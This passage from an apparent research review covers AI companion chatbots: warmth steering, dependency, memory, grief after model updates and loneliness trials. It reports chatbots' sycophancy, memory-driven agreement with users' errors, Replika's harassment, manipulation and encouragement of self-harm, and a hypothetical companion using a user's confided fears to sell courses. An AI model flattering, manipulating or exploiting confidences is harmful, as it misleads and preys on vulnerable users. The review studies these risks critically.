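number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected in one group − share affected in the other)

For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one additional person would be expected to fit the profile. The reported odds ratio implies that roughly 25% of people with the warmer version fit the profile, compared with 21% of those with the colder one. The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with policy topics. It was 11 for people who had both a warmer version and emotional topics compared with people who had neither, which implies shares of about 27% and 18%.

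The profile depends only on the direction of two trends, so this result doesn't mean one new addict for every 23 users. A person whose sadness at parting rose slightly while her ratings of the AI fell slightly would fit the profile. About a fifth of people who used a cold, formal chatbot for a few minutes a day also fit it, and it's hard to believe that all of them were becoming dependent. Part of the difference also restates the average results, since people tended to like the warmer versions less over time and the colder ones more.

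Kirk and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as "signals of dependency formation" and call for research on clinical signs of dependence. The pattern is still useful as a warning. If some people do become dependent, a gap between wanting and liking is a plausible early sign, and a company could check for it by asking users a few questions over several weeks. Someone vulnerable who talks to a companion for hours each night could be affected much more than the typical participant, but we can't tell from this trial how much more.

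### Friends, tools and conscious machines

One of the largest effects was on how people saw the AI. On a scale from tool to friend, the warmer versions moved ratings 14.5 points toward "friend", although the average participant still placed the AI nearer to "tool". Participants formed this view within the first week, and it then stayed stable.

Warmth also affected what people believed about AI in general. After a month with a warmer version, people rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on how conscious they seem. They also rated them 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, is self-aware, or feels pleasure and pain, though most still thought AI wasn't conscious. This second increase was absent in the single-session trial, so people may need repeated conversations to move from thinking that one chatbot seems to have feelings to believing that chatbots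 in general have them.

A changed belief about AI consciousness isn't a harm in itself, and how people should think about the question is contested. But how warm a company makes its product has no obvious bearing on whether the product is conscious, so it is a poor reason to change one's mind. Believing that a companion is conscious could also make it harder to leave. If the student comes to think that Theo can suffer, his claim to hate the evenings when she doesn't write will affect her more, which would strengthen what De Freitas calls caregiving capture.

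### Models have been getting warmer

Kirk and colleagues also gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as their steered Llama model at a strength of 0.28, which is over halfway from the unsteered model to the strength of 0.5 at which attachment peaked.

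Modern models may be so sociable because companies usually train on ratings of single interactions, where warm models have their greatest advantage. In the trial, a company relying on first-session ratings would have overestimated the warmer versions' lasting lead in engagingness nearly threefold. Companies now let users pick a tone, such as friendly or professional, which helps people who know what they want. But someone who chooses after trying each tone once is relying on the same misleading evidence.

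The trend is based on single replies scored by a machine, and it stops in 2025, so it doesn't show whether models from late 2026 are even warmer. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how much models reinforce parasocial behavior, uses multi-turn conversations, which are closer to how people build a relationship with a chatbot.

### Emotion without the rest

The main limit of these trials for studying emotion is that the steering vector changed many behaviors at once. Besides simulating more emotion, the warmer versions used more humor, disclosed more about themselves, claimed experiences they hadn't had, showed more interest in the user and were more sycophantic. Sycophancy on a standard test rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a wider range than the trials used. Ibrahim's team found that sycophancy alone makes people feel more understood by a chatbot. Any of these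 behaviors, or their combination, might therefore have caused the attachment in Kirk's trial.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separated emotion from some of the other cues. Its 244 participants labeled images with a chatbot that was right about the first twelve and wrong about the last eight. The chatbot then apologized and blamed working conditions such as dust, poor cooling and long hours. For half the participants, it expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness. For the other half, it gave the same excuses matter-of-factly. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot had a human name and picture, and whether it used emojis.

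Emotional language had the largest effect on empathy. People's sympathy for the chatbot averaged 4.8 out of 7 when it sounded upset and 3.3 when it didn't. When it sounded upset, they also saw it as having more of a mind, comforted it more, and were slightly more willing to help it in the future (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). A human name and picture increased sympathy less, from 3.7 to 4.3, and emojis didn't significantly affect it.

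So emotional language can make people care about a chatbot even when it has no history with them and has just ruined their work. But the session lasted about twenty minutes, and the only emotions expressed were unhappy ones. The study also didn't measure attachment, and feeling sorry for a chatbot is very different from missing it.

Companion apps both express emotions of their own and respond to the user's. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) found that people considered an emotionally sensitive chatbot more trustworthy and capable than an insensitive one, and were more willing to use it again. The two behaviors seem to affect beliefs about consciousness differently. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), people saw more consciousness in AI text that expressed its own feelings than in text that only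 recognized someone else's. That evidence is correlational, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, notes that it comes from a small Korean sample. If the result holds up, a company could make a chatbot sensitive to a user's distress without making it seem conscious.

Voice offers another way to isolate emotion, because software can read the same words in different tones. The results so far depend heavily on the situation. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), which tested synthetic Mandarin voices, an emotional tone raised trust from 3.06 to 3.67 in a shopping scenario, but an exaggerated one raised it only to 3.47. In one question-answering test, an emotional tone lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47, and one participant felt it didn't suit the context. Preferences for robot voices also varied by task. People who watched a robot helper in *EmojiVoice* (2025) preferred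 a pleasant voice to the most expressive one, while *I Know You're Listening* (2025) found that they preferred the most expressive voice for storytelling. These were all brief tests of trust and preference, and none involved a relationship.

The closest thing to a long test of emotional voice is a four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice had instructions to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's, while the neutral voice had instructions to stay formal and keep emotions in check. The version people were assigned had no significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence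 or problematic use.

This result differs from Kirk's trial, which found attachment, and it counts against the idea that an emotional manner is enough to make people dependent. But Fang and colleagues had half as many participants, so they could have missed a small effect, and their measures of dependence differed from Kirk's measure of sadness at parting. The engaging voice they tested also changed several things at once, including how lively the model was.

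The effects may also depend on culture. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more humanlike chatbot led people to send more messages (by 0.25 SD) but didn't increase trust everywhere. In exploratory analysis, Brazilian participants trusted it more and were more likely to see it as a friend. Kirk's results come from British adults and may not apply elsewhere.

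A better experiment would repeat Kirk's trial while changing only simulated emotion, which may soon be possible. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If researchers can steer these representations without also changing the chatbot's humor, flattery or invented memories, they could give one group a chatbot that says it missed them and another group an equally attentive one that never claims to feel anything.

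### Feelings about the world and feelings about the user

Emotion plays a different causal role in a feed. A person writes an angry post about cyclists or politicians, the anger draws replies, and the ranking algorithm shows the post to more people. The post can harm a reader, who is a bystander to the anger, by spoiling her mood (as Piccardi's results suggest hostile posts can), making her think worse of the people it attacks, or keeping her scrolling.

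When Theo says he has been worrying about the student, the emotion is about her. His message may improve her mood, as the warmer versions did in Kirk's trial. The risk is that she might infer that someone cares about her and will notice if she leaves. A test only for anger or distress in the text would rate Theo's message as harmless, and a test for attachment would miss most of what is wrong with the rant about cyclists.

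The division isn't perfect. An influencer who tells two million followers that she loves them is addressing emotion to the viewer through a feed, and a companion that expresses anger about the news to its user is acting much like an angry post. Friends on a feed also express real affection for each other. But the feed's operator can only choose among feelings that people have already expressed, while the maker of a relational agent can decide how much feeling the agent expresses, to whom and about what, as Kirk and colleagues did by changing one number.

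## What do memory and a lasting persona change?

After two months, the student would probably say that Theo knows her. Several parts of the software contribute to that impression, and the company can change any one of them while leaving the others alone:

- **Context** is the text of the current conversation, which lets Theo refer to something she typed ten minutes ago even if the app stores nothing overnight.
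- **Stored memory** consists of notes about her, such as the exam date. Before the app can look up a note, software has to extract it from an earlier conversation, a step that Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, link to sycophancy.
- **The persona** is Theo's character, including his invented past. In some apps, according to Scientific American, users can type in a back story that gives a companion "memories". Those are memories of a fictional life, not of the user.
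- **The weights** belong to the underlying model. When a company retrains or replaces it, every character that runs on it may start to write differently.

An update to the weights could therefore make Theo sound like someone else, even if he still had the right exam date and the same back story. If the app lost its notes instead, he would sound the same but have to ask what she was studying.

### A profile that talks

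The student's video app also keeps a record of her, but she can only guess what is in it from the exam clips it shows her. Theo asks her about the exam directly, so she learns what is stored about her by talking with a persona that seems to care about it.

Verì (2026), in *Relic and Gumi*, argues that memory and a lasting persona make mistakes more personal. A user may get some boring videos if a feed misjudges her, but feel that a friend wasn't listening if a companion misremembers her. Verì adds that even "a correct but mistimed memory can feel invasive." For example, the companion could be right about her father's temper and still be wrong to bring it up on her birthday.

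Verì's answer is a companion that separates what the system can observe, what researchers can review, what the character can remember and what the character can say. It is designed to remember only what the user has confirmed, with an expiry date for each memory and limits on how often the character may mention it. The evidence for the design is thin so far because the month-long pilot had only two participants, including Verì.

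Errors are easier to correct when an agent mentions what it remembers than when a feed keeps a profile the user doesn't see. If Theo says something false about the student's father, she can correct him at once, which is easier than finding TikTok's "Not Interested" control. But Theo mentions only part of what the company holds, and if he recalls a few things tactfully, she might think that is all it has.

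### Does memory make people attached?

The idea that users value a chatbot's memory is older than today's chatbots. In 2020, *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* quoted a Replika reviewer who liked that the chatbot "listens, remembers and responds back, like how a human would." Companies that charge extra for memory presumably also believe that users value it.

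The best direct test is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which half the participants had an AI with memory. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the summaries that the AI relied on. These included facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the advice the user had received, and anything the AI had said about its own identity.

Participants clearly noticed the memory, but most of its effects were null. The exceptions include two small shifts in how people saw AI. Those with the memory version placed the AI 3.0 points further from "tool" and toward "friend", about a fifth of the shift that warmth produced. They also rated AI assistants as seeming 4.5 points more conscious.

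One explanation is that people can mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13.2 points higher on whether it seemed to remember their earlier conversations. A friendly question like "How have you been holding up?" sounds like recall even if the model has no record of any earlier conversation.

Memory could still matter more in other settings. The trial's conversations were short, and half the participants were debating government policy, where being remembered may not matter much. Someone who has spent a year telling a companion about her mother's illness could care a great deal if it forgot. Memory might also make leaving harder without making the AI more likeable, because the user would have to tell a new companion everything again. Both groups talked to a model whose manner stayed the same from day to day, so the trial didn't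 test the effect of a stable persona.

People didn't seem to need memory to open up, either. Comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across the trial and was high in every condition, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. Memory does change how long a disclosure can affect replies, so the student's remark about her father can affect them for months instead of one evening.

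### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues tested whether stored notes make a model more sycophantic. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief to a chatbot, then asked a model a question on which that belief would lead it astray. The model received either nothing from the earlier conversation, the whole conversation, or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. The table gives results for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Each figure is the share of questions it had first answered correctly but now answered with the user's mistake:

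| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes did far more damage than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues think the main reason is that the extraction step records the user's claim but drops the chatbot's correction. In a variation where the chatbot criticized the user's view instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions barely changed (42.1% versus 43.7%). When the user also accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%.

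Memory could also help. When the user's stored belief was right and the model had at first been wrong, the notes led the model to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions. So the systems gave a lot of weight to the user's earlier beliefs, whether or not they were right. Keeping the chatbot's side of the conversation in the notes, or storing a summary instead of fragments, reduced the problem substantially.

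The users in these tests were simulated, and the moral questions had two options and a widely accepted answer, unlike real family quarrels. The effect on science questions was also small. Still, the same thing could happen in a companion app. If the student complains that her father is impossible, Theo might suggest that he is worried about her. But if the app stores only "her father is impossible", Theo will start next month's conversation from that complaint alone.

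Memory can also change the tone of replies. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models with memory used more deferential and agreeable language than the same models without it, whatever the simulated user's background. More sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalize more often.

A long conversation may cause trouble even without stored notes. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It gave no figures for how quickly this happens, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

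### From confidant to adviser or seller

People usually have some control over what each friend or adviser knows about them. A general-purpose assistant makes this harder because it can be both a confidant and a shopping adviser, using the same memory in both roles.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) documents part of this problem by testing cases where a memory system retrieves a user's earlier belief, preference or decision for a new task that calls for facts or more recent information. Companies already move information between products. Meta, for example, uses AI chats to personalize ads. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (Lee, 2024) warns about such sharing across apps and notes that human therapists have strict duties of confidentiality that AI therapists may lack.

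An assistant could also use memory in a more troubling way, though these sources don't document it. Suppose the student, looking for comfort, tells her assistant, Theo, that she is terrified of failing again. A month later she asks whether an expensive tutoring course is worth the money, and Theo mentions how awful she felt the last time she failed. That might be considerate, as it might be from a good friend. It would be exploitative if the company earned a commission and had tuned Theo to sell courses. According to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a companion that pressured people to act against their own interests for the company's benefit would conflict with consumer protection doctrines on undue influence and pressure. But the student would first have to notice the pressure, and she might think Theo was looking out for her.

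A feed could also show her ads for tutors after she watches clips about exams, but she would see them as ads from a tutoring company, not as advice from someone she had confided in.

### Mourning a software update

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes two cases in which a company changed a chatbot that many people were attached to, giving researchers a chance to study what happens when a familiar persona disappears. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected paying adults in other countries, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which it had announced in advance and which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

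De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after these updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Of the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on Replika forums and 15% on ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". On both sets of forums, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

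The timing strongly suggests that the updates caused the reaction. For Replika, the researchers found no similar shift around the same date a year earlier, or after a different update that June. How many users grieved is much less clear, because posts in the Replika data rose from about 93 a day to 374, and upset people may have posted more. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labeled as sad, and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing it completely. The posts are not clinical assessments, and Reddit users are probably more committed than most users. De Freitas told Boles that he expects them to react more strongly than the average person.

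In surveys by the same researchers, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, and ranked only a close family member higher. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship they were asked about. Most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so the Replika figures are a poor guide to the typical user.

The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On average, they rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for the companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose the companion as a favorite app (about 75 for both), but to mourn the companion more. The users came from Replika's own online communities, where the company's chief executive had helped to post the survey, so they are likely to be among its keenest customers.

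### Imagined updates

Reddit posts can't isolate which feature of an update hurts, so the researchers ran experiments with people who used a range of companion apps. In one, 320 users imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original companion:

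| Imagined update | Mourning with no way back (0–100) | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| The companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back to the earlier version reduced people's mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but didn't come close to eliminating it. When the companion hadn't changed, the same option made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change.

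In another experiment, 302 participants imagined that a companion either stayed the same, got better at understanding language, or became able to talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. Average mourning was 14 for no change, 21 for the language update and 40 for the update involving other users. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, but many evidently didn't want it to love other users too.

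In both experiments, people mourned more when they felt the update had replaced the companion with someone else. They were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary update, and people can be wrong about how they would feel. Still, the results help explain the Reddit posts, in which users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

### Which part was the companion?

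Users disagree about what has to survive for a companion to remain the same one. Some ChatGPT users in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) tried to preserve theirs after updates by writing instructions for how it should behave or moving it to another company's model. The persona and the shared history seem to be enough for them. Other users also care about the underlying model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* quotes one who said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People can't copy GPT-4o the way they can copy a character description or their old chats, because OpenAI runs it on its own computers.

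Those users depended on OpenAI's decisions. After an outcry over GPT-5, the company made older models available again, but Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* reports that users complained GPT-4o now refused sexual role-play. Futurism thought this was probably a safety change that followed a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who killed himself. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) described users as angry and grieving. Many said the newer models lacked GPT-4o's emotion.

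On July 15, 2026, the day a national rule on humanlike AI took effect in China, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the custom personas users had built but kept their assistants. They had given users ten days' notice. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that some people on the social platform Rednote mourned personas modeled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry at losing, on such short notice, a companion they had talked to daily for two years and come to see as a lover. Some parents who had worried about how much their young children used these characters were relieved.

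Those reactions are individual posts, with no count of how common each was. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, but that figure includes people who only wanted help with homework. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed persona users to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with characters.

### When a safety update hurts

The companies' motives in these cases look fairly benign. Replika was responding to a regulator worried about children, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, and the Chinese apps were complying with a new rule. Given what Ibrahim's team found about sycophancy, a less flattering ChatGPT may well be better for most people, but it can still hurt someone who was attached to the old version.

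Feeds have only a weak parallel to this. A platform can ban an influencer, and fans grieve when a celebrity dies or a favorite character leaves a show. But a banned influencer still exists and may turn up on another site. If a ranking update buried the stranger who failed his exam, the student might miss his videos, but the update couldn't make him colder toward her. The maker of a relational agent can make the figure a person is attached to colder, overnight and for every user at once. It can also remove the figure entirely, as happened when the companion app Soulmate shut down and, according to Lee, left many users distraught.

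Knox and colleagues list potentially harmful traits of AI companions, including that the product can be shut down and that the relationship has no natural endpoint. De Freitas suggests that repeated updates could also make users anxious about a companion that hasn't changed yet, as people can become anxious about an unreliable partner. This suggestion is plausible but untested.

The severity of the distress is uncertain. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, notes that the increase in negative Replika posts lasted close to a month, longer than an ordinary complaint about software, but this doesn't show how long any one person suffered. Another review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, finds that the available evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*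 points out that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing support, and partly a consumer protection issue, though the risk could be more extreme for the few users with delusional attachments.

Under Knox's definition of harm, a company could be right to make a safety change and still do harm if a gentler way of making it would have left users better off. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) say in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships should end. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum, their recommendations include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and copies of old chats that users can read.

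Letting users return to the old version might also help, as it did in the experiment with imagined updates, but a company can't offer this permanently if the old version was dangerous. It could keep that version available for a few weeks, with the most harmful behavior removed, so that people could say goodbye. Nobody has tested whether this reduces grief. Doubao and Qwen's users had ten days' notice and some still mourned, though they might have grieved more without it.

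## What harm has been measured in people who use companions?

When a company changes a companion overnight, it is easy to tell when users' distress began. A gradual harm such as increased loneliness is harder to detect, because people who use companions may have been lonely before they started. The clearest test is to randomly assign some people to use a companion and others to do something else, and several teams have done this for periods of days or weeks.

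### Trials lasting several weeks

The largest trial is the four-week ChatGPT study by Fang and colleagues, whose participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about eleven per person per day. Whether they had text or voice made no significant difference, but people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it, so this second finding is a correlation even though it comes from a trial. A breakup, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

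Everyone in that trial had a chatbot, so it couldn't compare having one with having none. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, made that comparison by assigning 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in "social health" (a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships), or in how they thought the activity had affected their dealings with family and friends.

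A null result from 155 people doesn't rule out small effects. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 SD. It would usually miss one of 0.2 SD, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim's team found with sycophantic chatbots. So ten minutes a day of Replika probably doesn't do great damage to the average adult within three weeks.

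One difference was that, after one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 there was no significant gap. The reason for the difference is unclear. Chatting may have reminded people that they enjoy company, or it may have left them wanting something Replika didn't provide.

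Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships, but seeing it as humanlike didn't predict their social health scores. Guingrich and Graziano think the larger effects may be cause for concern, because people who want company are more likely to see a chatbot as humanlike.

### Relief that doesn't build up

The evidence of benefit is strongest for the minutes just after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after fifteen minutes of one of five activities:

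| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, although it ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. People also felt less lonely after talking to it than they had expected. But the groups were small and started at quite different levels of loneliness, so the exact ranking isn't very reliable. About half the recruits were excluded for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when the researchers included them.

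Of all the groups in these trials, the YouTube group came closest to using a feed, since people could watch whatever they liked and browse the comments. Their loneliness fell by 3 points, just short of statistical significance, while the chatbot group's fell by almost 7. This is weak evidence that an agent relieves loneliness better than a feed does, at least over 15 minutes.

In a second trial, people had the same kind of chat every day for a week. The chatbot kept relieving loneliness, but De Freitas writes in his later review that the benefits did not accumulate across sessions. On this evidence, a companion can provide useful short-term relief but doesn't treat the cause of loneliness. In the chatbot group, 23% dropped out, compared with 14% of a control group that only had to fill in a short survey, so the people who finished may have liked the chatbot more than most.

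De Freitas also cites evidence of a longer-lasting benefit. Over six weeks, college students who had a companion designed for well-being did better emotionally than students who didn't, and felt less lonely and more connected to their university. The comparison group got no app, so some of the benefit could have come from expecting the app to help. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all companions have the same effect, especially since the makers of Replika and of a wellness app want users to do different things.

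### A chatbot or another student

For a lonely person, the most useful comparison may be between a chatbot and another person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, some texted a randomly assigned first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to be a supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Li reports in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the team registered its plan in advance.

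Only the students who texted another student became significantly less lonely. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for students who used the chatbot or kept a journal. Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, which fits the brief relief found in De Freitas's experiments.

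Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can give care as well as get it, and a chatbot gives them no chance to do that. A companion that claims to need its user does offer something like that chance, but the trial didn't test whether caregiving capture is what makes companions effective against loneliness.

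There are other explanations. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people. University students are surrounded by possible friends, and UBC quotes the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, as saying that companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly.

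The team also warns that its results don't show that chatbots harm anyone. Whether they do depends on what using a chatbot is compared with, as in Knox's definition of harm. A student loses nothing by talking to Sam instead of writing a line in a journal, but may lose a good deal by talking to Sam instead of to the person in the next room.

### What happens when people stop

These trials gave chatbots to people who might not otherwise have used them. Zhao and colleagues instead studied people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, paying them $40 a week to give up AI. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and interacted more with other people than those who stopped for one day.

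This is the best causal evidence so far that AI displaces human contact, and it comes from people who rarely used AI for companionship. About a fifth of them had never used it for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants may take away opportunities for connection even when people use them for practical tasks. For example, an office worker who used to ask a colleague for help with a spreadsheet, and chat with her while he was there, can now ask ChatGPT.

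If that explanation is right, an agent can displace a relationship without simulating one. The loss would resemble the time people lose to a feed more than any effect of Theo sounding worried. A trial in which people give up companion apps specifically could show whether the simulated relationship adds to the loss.

Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The one-day control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People who couldn't imagine going two weeks without ChatGPT presumably didn't sign up, so the results may be less informative about the most attached users than about anyone else.

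The result can be consistent with Guingrich and Graziano's, although the two appear to conflict. Using an unfamiliar app for ten minutes a day takes little of a person's time, and three weeks may be too short for it to replace other habits. Someone who has used an assistant for months has had time to drop some. Starting and stopping use can also have different effects, as switching X's ranking on and off did when researchers tested it.

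### A year with Character.AI

The evidence over longer periods comes from repeated surveys of the same people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. They measured how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for companionship, and how much users confided in them.

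None of these at the start of the year directly predicted well-being at the end, after accounting for initial well-being and later use. The associations that the researchers found were indirect. At follow-up, people whose use was more intensive spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the association that runs through in-person contact:

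−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

These figures are in standard deviations (SD). If one person's use is 1 SD more intensive than another's, the model predicts that the first person's well-being will be about 0.02 SD lower by this route, which is roughly the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, because participants reported their in-person contact only at follow-up, when they also reported their current chatbot use and well-being. The results are equally consistent with chatbot use reducing time with friends and with people turning to a chatbot after their friends have moved away.

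Almost 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the platform the researchers used to recruit them. Those who did return had been less intensive users and had started with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no statistical adjustment can show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

Two other findings are easier to interpret. Of the 439 people who returned to the survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so leaving is common. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A habit that starts as entertainment can become a relationship, which is a reason to study people for longer than a month. This survey doesn't show how that change affects them.

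### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times in a year, which gave them a better chance of establishing whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the sample was 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. At any given time, 26% to 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

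Emotional isolation, measured with a single question, predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which rests on one survey question in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions. He advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use. He guesses that chatbots are like junk food, pleasant at the time but less nourishing than the human company they replace.

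Surveys taken at a single moment can't show whether loneliness comes before or after companion use, but they are evidence against a simple link between the two. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half the variation in loneliness, using factors such as neuroticism, social network size and problematic use, but usage didn't directly predict loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed data from 467 people who used AI socially, three quarters of them with a general-purpose assistant. People with closer bonds were much more likely to say that the AI gave them a sense of care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly related to overall loneliness.

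The main gap in the evidence is about teenagers. Much of the public worry is about children, but the trials and year-long surveys enrolled adults or university students. A survey of 1,060 American teenagers, summarized by De Freitas, found that a third had at some point chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. This is direct displacement of human contact, though the finding doesn't show whether the person would have been available or helpful. In the same survey, 18% used companions to practice social interaction, which might lead to more human contact.

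### What the conversations contain

Researchers can also look for harm in the conversations themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* draws on 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In 63.2% of the conversations, the user showed at least one behavior relevant to emotional overreliance, such as depending mainly on the AI for comfort or letting it make important judgments. These behaviors appeared in only 9.8% of users' turns, and the study doesn't treat them as harmful in themselves. It found observable harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

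In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found harmful behavior by Replika in 29.3% of 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from Reddit. Users chose which excerpts to share, so the percentage is weak evidence of how common such behavior is in ordinary conversations. The latest posts are from March 2023, before most current models existed.

The collection does list the kinds of harmful behavior that can occur, including sexual harassment, verbal abuse, manipulation and other relational wrongs, encouragement of self-harm, misinformation and violations of privacy. The agent sometimes started the harm itself and sometimes went along with something the user had brought up.

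### Deaths and delusions

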